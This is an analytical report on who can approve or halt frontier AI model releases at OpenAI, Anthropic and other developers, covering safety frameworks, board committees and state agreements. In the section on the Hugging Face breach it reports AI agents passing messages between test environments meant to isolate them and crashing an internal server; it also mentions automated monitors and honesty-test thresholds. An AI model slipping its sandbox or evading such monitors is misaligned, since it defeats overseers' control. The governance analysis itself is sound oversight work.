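OpenAI responded by giving some employees a stronger power over training and testing than the advisory group has over releases. Automated monitors now watch its most capable models during this work and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They do not have to persuade the chief executive first. The company also requires models to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

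The difference may arise because a false alarm in training wastes a few hours of computing, while a delayed release can lose a company customers and revenue. Even so, OpenAI evidently does not consider a power to stop work unmanageable in itself.

### How five other developers divide the work

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now SpaceXAI) each published a safety framework in 2025. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the roles set out in them may have changed since.

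Amazon and Meta follow much the same pattern as OpenAI. Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the staff who test a model report any dangerous result to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice president over the team that built it, who is the executive most likely to want the release. Senior leadership approves the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, research and product teams review the residual risk, with specialists from other fields as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards.

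Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the final decision to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation to deploy, in which staff must argue that the safeguards are adequate and that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. The framework does not say that staff may withhold this recommendation. If they could, the arrangement would come close to joint approval.

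Google DeepMind's written policy gives reviewers the most power. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can be released only after a "corporate governance function" finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An earlier version of the framework named internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that could approve the company's response to such a model. A council that has not finished its review therefore holds up the release, as a bank's model approver would. The framework does not specify whether the chief executive can overrule a council.

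xAI's *Risk Management Framework* relies more on numbers. For example, the company accepts a model for deployment if it lies in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty, and if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of certain forbidden questions. A fixed number leaves executives less room to reinterpret a bad result, but it protects the public only as well as the number does. A model that lies 49% of the time would meet the first standard.

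| Developer | Who reviews | Who decides | Release against reviewers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Allowed; leadership can also decide without the group |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance body | The same body | Not described |
| Meta | Research and product teams, other specialists as needed | Leadership team | Not described |
| Microsoft | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not described |
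| Amazon | Staff who test the model | Senior leadership | Not described |
| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | Not named | Not described |

Where the last column is blank, the framework has no procedure for overriding reviewers, but executives can usually still do so under their general authority to run the company, without meeting any conditions or keeping a special record. OpenAI's terms are unfavorable to its advisory group, but employees and outsiders can at least read them.

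### Should leadership decide?

One argument for leaving the decision with the chief executive is that one person is then accountable for accepting the risk. If a release kills people, directors, courts and the public know whom to question, whereas the members of a committee could each blame the others.

People who want to hold a company's leader accountable also need to know what the safety group told that leader. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, the company promises to tell the public its own reasons for the decision. It doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation, so a chief executive could reject it without anyone outside the company finding out. This kind of accountability works mainly after a disaster, when investigators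 can demand the files.

Leadership also sees benefits that safety reviewers have little reason to consider. People will blame reviewers for approving a model that helps criminals attack a hospital, but hardly anyone will think of them if a delay leaves the hospital's engineers without a tool that would have found the security flaw first. Reviewers may therefore block too much. In its August 7 announcement, OpenAI argued that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers find them, and someone has to weigh that benefit against the danger.

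The need to weigh benefits against risks is a good reason to let leadership choose among releases that are safe enough, but a weaker reason to let it judge whether a release is safe enough. Under OpenAI's framework, the test is whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. Its list of what the advisory group should consider includes the model's capabilities, the safeguards and the risk already present from other companies' models, but not the benefits of the release. By that standard, a model's usefulness does not make up for a poor filter. Microsoft's test does include benefits, so the argument fits its framework better. But a chief executive is not a neutral judge of benefits, since many of them go to the company first, as revenue or a lead over competitors.

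The third argument is that requiring the group's consent could cause deadlock. The group could stop a release by never finishing its review, and a few cautious members could in effect control the company's product schedule. OpenAI's clause on filibusters rules this out. Someone must be able to end a dispute, but it need not be the person who wants the release. A bank can send a dispute to a committee or the chief risk officer, and an AI developer could send one to its board. The model stays unreleased until the dispute ends. This delay can be expensive and postpones any good the model would do, but the company may be unable to undo a release that goes wrong.

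Speed matters most when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, and the chief executive should be able to switch it off without waiting for a committee. Under the fast track in Appendix B, the group processes a report urgently while its chair coordinates with leadership on an immediate response. But the clause that lets leadership act without the group covers releasing a model as well as withdrawing one. OpenAI could limit the clause to decisions that restrict or withdraw a model, and require the group's finding, with a deadline, before any release. The chief executive would still make the final decision.

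## Approval shared by the chief executive and a safety officer

Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together judge whether the company has assessed its catastrophic risks adequately, and decide on the deployment and development plans that follow. The policy has been in force since July 8. OpenAI's chief executive may decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's policy has no provision allowing its chief executive to decide without the officer, but it also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

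### From Risk Report to decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers how the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards and the residual risk, and it explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The company's experts write a draft, and other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

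The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who make "the ultimate determination." They promptly send their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the directors. If a tester objected that 9 failures in 60 were too many for the filter in the earlier example, the directors would see the objection only after the chief executive and the officer had decided.

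These approval steps apply to reports, each of which covers the models that are public on a given date, so a model released in October might first appear in a report in December. If a new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analyzed publicly, the company publishes a separate analysis of its risks, but the policy sets out no approval steps for that analysis.

The officer's power over a single release comes from a listed duty, "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments." The policy does not define "relevant," but the officer's duties also include making judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so an officer who wanted a say over a release could presumably rule that it was relevant.

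### Whether either can refuse

The wording of Anthropic's policy mostly supports the reading that the chief executive and the safety officer must both approve. Reports go to both for "final review and approval," and where the board must also consent, the policy contrasts this with approval by "just the CEO and RSO." Listing approval among the officer's duties would serve little purpose if the chief executive's consent were enough.

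However, the policy does not state that either can block the other. Suppose the officer refuses to sign because of the filter. The chief executive could claim final authority as head of the company, ask the board to decide or appoint a different officer. The policy does not address any of these options. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to ask how the company would resolve disagreements among management, the board and the Trust, and who ensures that it has the required approvals before it proceeds.

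Some other provisions strengthen the officer's position. The chief executive cannot change the policy alone, because he and the officer propose changes together and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board.

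A chief executive who released a model without the officer's approval would break Anthropic's policy, but not necessarily California law. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and meets its legal obligations through separate documents.

The arrangement is best understood as joint approval with no written way to resolve a disagreement between the two. The officer is still in a stronger position than OpenAI's advisory group, because Anthropic's chief executive would have to explain why he did not need an approval that the policy calls for.

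### Who holds the post

In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become Responsible Scaling Officer. He succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. The current policy does not name the officer.

Few people would understand the evidence better than a chief scientist, and a co-founder can tell the chief executive that he is wrong without much fear for his career. Kaplan also has formal standing as an owner. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, the co-founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

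But a chief scientist lacks the independence that bank supervisors look for. He helps lead the research that produces the models, and a bank following the 2011 American guidance would not normally let its head of modeling validate the bank's models. Like the chief executive, he also gains when the company does well. Two founders with similar interests and the same information will probably agree most of the time, so the second approval may seldom delay a release that the chief executive wants. An outsider would be more independent but easier for the company to replace.

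The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" and does not specify who appoints or can remove that person. Without a special rule, the chief executive could presumably give the job to someone else, subject to the board. The policy does require complaints about the officer's conduct to go to at least one board member. A similar rule that only the board or the Trust could remove the officer would place little burden on Anthropic and would make it safer for the officer to refuse approval.

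### When the board and the Trust must approve

Anthropic may argue that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. It calls this marginal risk analysis. For example, if testers get past Anthropic's filter in 9 of 60 attempts but a competitor's model gives the same help with no filter, an attacker gains little from Anthropic's model.

If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so each has a binding veto.

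The extra scrutiny is justified because, if every developer points to the others, the total risk can keep rising while each company truthfully reports that it added only a little. When Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a comparison with other developers, it must also report what it knows about their safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

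Whether a report needs approval from the board and the Trust depends on which argument the company uses, not on how dangerous the model is. If Anthropic defended a moderately dangerous model by comparing it with rivals' models, and a far more dangerous one by the medical research it would speed up, only the report on the first would need their approval. The policy also does not specify who judges whether a comparison played a "major role." The officer, who interprets the policy, would probably have to decide, and so would help determine whether anyone else gets a veto.

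The Trust is further from management than the board is. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director, and the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. According to the prospectus, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. This gives it influence over every decision the board makes, but replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to stop one release.

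The prospectus is less specific about releases. According to Sharma's summary, Anthropic decides case by case, and an internal team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, the company may delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Sharma turns to the Responsible Scaling Policy to identify who decides.

The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, so in a dispute with both the founders and the company, enforcement would depend mostly on the trustees.

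### Outside reviewers who comment

Since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects, and must brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can therefore get a second opinion even if management did not ask for one.

External review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, meaning that the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the report's conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

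The external reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, which makes them more independent than a bank's own validators. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and they can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. But their comments usually arrive after the chief executive and the safety officer have made the original decision, too late to affect it. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

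In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that its AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. The policy's threshold is a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted text. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

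METR published its review on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether METR's review influenced this decision. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not describe publicly, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for the new finding.

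Even if METR had been certain, it could not have stopped a release. Anthropic calls external review an experiment because there are no well-established organizations or procedures for it. The company wants the reviewers' judgments to carry weight with the public and its employees. A reviewer with a veto would have to be ready whenever Anthropic wanted to release a model, not just when it published a report. Anthropic would also have more reason to look for a lenient reviewer, although the Trust could reject its choice. These practical obstacles give Anthropic less reason to reject a weaker rule, a 30-day wait for comments before it releases its most dangerous models, than to reject a veto.

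### The pledge to pause, and what replaced it

The officer's approval had a different meaning under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), because Anthropic then described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The policy required safeguards for each capability threshold. For example, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals to acceptable levels. An officer who found the explanation inadequate could argue that the policy itself prohibited the release.

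Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons as a firm commitment, so an officer can still reject a filter weaker than the company's earlier ones. But it turned many of the stricter requirements for more capable models into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For those models, the chief executive and the officer mainly have to judge whether the benefits justify the risk. An officer who objects must now win an argument on that question, and the chief executive's opinion counts as much as the officer's.

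Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund describe a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a very expensive upgrade or even a pause.

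The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself.

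Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers the situation Anthropic worries about most, in which a careless rival is close behind.

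Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favorably because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they argue that Anthropic could have made more commitments of its own, such as requiring board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level, which they consider a relatively small burden.

Requiring the board to approve a release is compatible with the collective action problem, which explains why Anthropic will not promise to stop while its rivals continue, because the board could take those rivals into account and still approve the release. The requirement would take some time and oblige directors to put their names to the decision. It would also close the gap in the present rule, because the most dangerous models would go to the board whichever argument the company used to defend them.

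Anthropic can still pause releases when no rule requires it to. On November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing it down. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so caution does not always lose a company its investors' support. However, the pause is poor evidence of the officer's power, because a chief executive who wants to wait does not need anyone else to refuse approval.

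## Board committees that can delay or stop a release

OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, but a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, can stop him. The committee could only make recommendations when OpenAI's board created it in May 2024. Since October 2025, OpenAI's agreements with two state governments have recognized the committee's authority to halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

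### From recommendations to a power to halt

OpenAI (2024) described the original committee's job as advising the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its leaders were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Altman was also the chief executive, so he was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security.

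The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, and in September 2024 the board made it an independent oversight committee. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman had left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general.

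According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee could, "along with the full board," delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. OpenAI did not specify whether the committee could use this delaying veto alone or needed the support of the full board, which included Altman.

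The committee's powers came up again when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. State attorneys general in the United States make sure that charities serve their stated purposes, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the plan for about a year. In September 2025 they warned the board that their offices would require and enforce safe deployment, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). They agreed not to object only after OpenAI accepted their conditions.

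### What the agreements provide

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27. Under paragraph 11, the committee keeps the power it already had to make the company reduce a model's risks. It can go as far as stopping a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release." The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of Delaware's conditions, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), describes this power in nearly the same words.

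Suppose OpenAI's tests put a model below the High threshold for biological weapons, so the Preparedness Framework does not require a Safeguards Report. If the committee suspects that the tests missed something, it can still demand a filter or stop the release without showing that the company broke its own rules. Paragraph 11 also does not require the committee to lift a halt once the company meets certain conditions, so on paper the power goes further than the delaying veto of 2024.

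Paragraph 9 may go further still by calling for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company would then need the committee's approval before releasing a model, whereas a power to halt works only if the committee acts in time. The contract would presumably settle which power the committee has, but OpenAI has not made it public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the original reorganization plan, says OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

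The extent of the committee's power over training is also unclear. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the only drastic measure named in paragraph 11 is halting a release. The committee could argue that pausing a training run is also a mitigation measure.

Under paragraph 8, the company's directors and the committee's members must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director therefore may not oppose a delay because it would reduce revenue, but could still argue that a quick release serves the mission, for example by helping hospitals find security flaws. An outsider would have trouble proving that revenue was the real reason.

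### What the attorneys general can do

If the company released a model despite a halt, the Foundation could respond first, by trying to enforce its contract with the company or by having its board remove the company's directors. California's attorney general could also sue in San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides have agreed to settle disputes under the memorandum. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. California also reserved all its existing rights, including the right to supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the state considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be all of humanity.

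The memorandum gives the attorney general no direct power to stop a release, and it sets no fines. A lawsuit would take much longer than a release, so a judge could probably only order the company to switch the model off after its release.

The attorney general might also learn of a dispute too late. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or an amendment that weakens the special shares through which it controls the company. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not have to give notice of a release. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require the 21 days' notice. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the staff could ask about disputes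 then.

The agreements protect the committee's authority but do not require it to order a halt. If the committee lets a dangerous model through, the company has not defied an order, so an attorney general would have to argue that directors had neglected the mission, which would be much harder to prove. California's attorney general has still shown interest in safety failures that involve no release. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreement, reports that the office is investigating the Hugging Face breach.

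### How the agreements fit with the Preparedness Framework

Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the committee can review leadership's decisions and the board can reverse them, but the committee cannot halt a release itself. OpenAI signed the memorandum six months later and has not updated the framework to match. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework also predates OpenAI's division into a nonprofit and a company, each with its own board. The framework's references to "the board" could now mean either one.

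If the two texts conflict, the agreements should prevail. OpenAI made them with state governments and can't withdraw from California's on its own, whereas the framework is a company policy that leadership can revise.

The company can often follow both, because leadership can decide to release a model and the committee can then halt it. But if paragraph 9 means that a major release needs the committee's approval, the framework misleadingly gives leadership "all final decisions." The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the reorganization, and Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The framework may therefore have understated the committee's role from the start.

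The full board of the Foundation might also be able to overrule the committee. Boards can usually change or dissolve their own committees, and the memorandum does not clearly rule this out. It requires only that the attorney general receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The committee therefore appears to have a binding veto over the chief executive, but possibly not over the board.

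It is also unclear whether the committee's contractual rights will survive OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that they will.

### What Kolter has said about using the power

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." In many other cases, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which delayed the release. He said it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its authority.

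The two formal requests are the best public evidence that the committee has influence, and they are the kind of evidence American bank supervisors looked for in 2011. But how much they show depends on how many releases the committee has reviewed, and OpenAI hasn't published that number.

Kolter's word "requested" leaves some doubt about the committee's power. He used the same word with Fortune in 2025, although the memorandum lets the committee "require" measures. If management has agreed to every request, its ability to refuse one is untested. The informal delays are better evidence of the committee's power, because a question can hold up a release only if the company waits for the answer. They suggest that the company treats the committee's review as required for at least some major models.

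### What the committee needs to use its power

The committee can stop a dangerous release only if it knows about the danger in time. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for releases. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety and security. But this right doesn't help him if management doesn't inform the directors. Before the committee existed, OpenAI released ChatGPT without first informing the board, according to former director Shivon Zilis's testimony in the Musk trial, as reported by California Insider.

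The Hugging Face breach shows how many decisions can pass before a board might hear of a problem. According to Not For Private Gain:

- As early as May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents were exchanging messages from test environments meant to keep them apart.
- On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' cyber skills but advised that they did not need to stop it.
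- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these events as they happened. The committee has since overseen the company's investigation.

Early notice does little to help the committee if the briefing omits bad news. OpenAI's leaders brief it on releases that they want or have already approved. Even if they are honest, they may leave out a tester's doubts because they consider the matter settled. A case involving the ice cream maker Blue Bell suggests how little information can reach a board. In a Delaware trial in February 2026, a judge noted that one of the company's directors had kept detailed notes of monthly board meetings. Those notes never mentioned listeria in the years before a fatal outbreak in 2015, according to *Blue Bell Board’s Scant Listeria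 Notes Raise Questions* (2026). However, the company's leaders defended the flow of information, and one director's notes may be incomplete.

In 2024, OpenAI promised that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams, which would let members check what management told them. That check works only if employees speak freely, which the three dismissed safety researchers doubt. According to Korbak and colleagues, two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, one as the main technical contact for METR. OpenAI could make the committee less dependent on contact with employees by having the Safety Advisory Group send it every recommendation, including any dissent, at the same time as the chief executive.

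The committee also needs people who can test management's claims. It became more independent when the five senior employees left in 2024, but it lost much of its knowledge of the models. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization."

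The Foundation could probably get more help if it asked. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The committee could use this right to request two or three engineers who would report only to it and repeat the most important tests.

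OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even with limited access, the assessors' findings could also help the committee check management's account, provided the committee received them before a release.

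Part-time directors are also short of time. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its Critical cyber capability. The committee may well have followed the work for weeks, but if it first saw the final evidence when OpenAI announced that capability, it had only two days to judge the safeguards. A right of approval would give members time to read the reports.

### Who sits on the committee

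Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The table lists him and Kolter with the three other members OpenAI named in 2024, all of whom were still directors that month.

| Member | On the company's board? | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | No, but may attend its meetings | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
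| Paul Christiano | No, but a non-voting observer | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; adviser at a US government AI institute |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Chief executive of Quora |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Former head of US Cyber Command |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Former general counsel of Sony |

Three of the five therefore also help govern the company whose releases they may have to stop. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Delaware's conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment met that deadline with about six weeks to spare. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's board. But even the *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by critics, accepts that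 Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

Some members also have business ties to OpenAI. Quora's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. The *Report Card* adds that D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Such interests give a director a reason to hope that a release goes ahead, though they don't prove that he will put profit first.

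The Foundation itself has a similar interest. It received about 26% of the company in the reorganization, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A director with no personal investment might still reason that a higher share price will pay for more medical research. Paragraph 8 appears to forbid that reasoning in safety decisions, because it excludes shareholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a shareholder.

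The overlap also weakens the Foundation's strongest threat, dismissing the company's directors. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the reorganization, pointed out that the two boards were then identical except for Kolter. Most of the Foundation's directors would therefore have to remove themselves from the company's board to carry out the threat.

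Christiano strengthens the committee, although he has only one of its five votes. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he can question the company's tests in detail. He also believes the danger is serious. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

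### Does the power to overrule make the committee the real decider?

Because the committee can overrule release decisions, it arguably controls them, and OpenAI's leadership decides only within limits that the committee sets. If the committee would reject a filter that fails in 9 of 60 attempts, a sensible chief executive will have the filter repaired before presenting the model. The committee then never has to halt a release, so counting only halts would underestimate its power.

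The argument assumes that the chief executive expects the committee to find out about the filter and to act. Suppose the committee hears about it on Sunday evening, the day before the launch. Customers have prepared for the new model, and a competitor is about to release its own. To stop the launch, three members must quickly agree that management has misjudged evidence that the members have hardly had time to read. If they hear about the filter only after the launch, they must also take a product away from people who already use it. Members with moderate doubts will probably let the release stand. A chief executive who expects this has little reason to repair the filter first, and in practice he decides whether the model is released.

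Kolter's testimony supports the first view for major releases, since the committee asked questions before its final review and models were not released until it had answers. The testimony also counters part of a criticism by Weissman, an opponent of the reorganization, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Two formal delays are some evidence that it has, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how long they lasted or what changed as a result.

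The committee probably has less influence over testing and training than over releases. Nothing public suggests that anyone consulted it before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July 2026, and there was no launch date to prompt a consultation. OpenAI could address both problems by requiring that the committee receive the full evidence at least two weeks before a major release and be told within a day when a model escapes its test environment.

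### Other developers' boards

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a Risk Report only when the company relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. OpenAI's committee can intervene whatever argument the company uses, so its stated power over releases is broader.

In their safety frameworks, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do not name the board as the decision-maker on releases. Their boards may still have the power to halt a release under the company's bylaws or a committee's charter. A board can also usually instruct or dismiss the chief executive. But a board that relies only on this general authority has to decide for itself when a model is dangerous enough to justify stepping in, and it may not receive regular briefings to inform that decision.

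## What happened when reviewers objected

Few disputes between safety reviewers and the people who wanted a release have become public. What is known about them comes from leaks, lawsuits and companies' own accounts, which seldom identify who made the final decision. In some of the cases below, a test result counted against the release, but no one is known to have objected.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the Deployment Safety Board

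OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it included an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though it said approval came later. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023.

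According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

Hagey also reports a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not confirm this. Murati gave a similar account under oath in a video deposition, which was played in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, 2023. Eleven days later the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within a week.

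The safety board does not object to a model in any of these accounts. If a release requires prior approval, a missing approval should be enough to stop it, but nothing on Microsoft's computers kept its engineers from running the test in India without one. Somebody has to check for the approval before users get the model, and Toner and Murati found out what they did only because they asked.

### Warnings at Google and Meta

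Google's launch of Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT, is the clearest known case of managers overriding reviewers. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that members of Google's AI governance team had concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled them, and Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

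Gennai gave a different account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. In both accounts the reviewers could only advise, but the accounts differ on what the senior leaders read. If Gennai softened the conclusion before passing it on, those leaders may not have known they were overriding the reviewers.

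Google had made the opposite choice a few years earlier. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives refused to let engineers release an earlier chatbot, Meena, because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. No competitor had a popular chatbot then, whereas by March 2023 ChatGPT had been public for almost four months.

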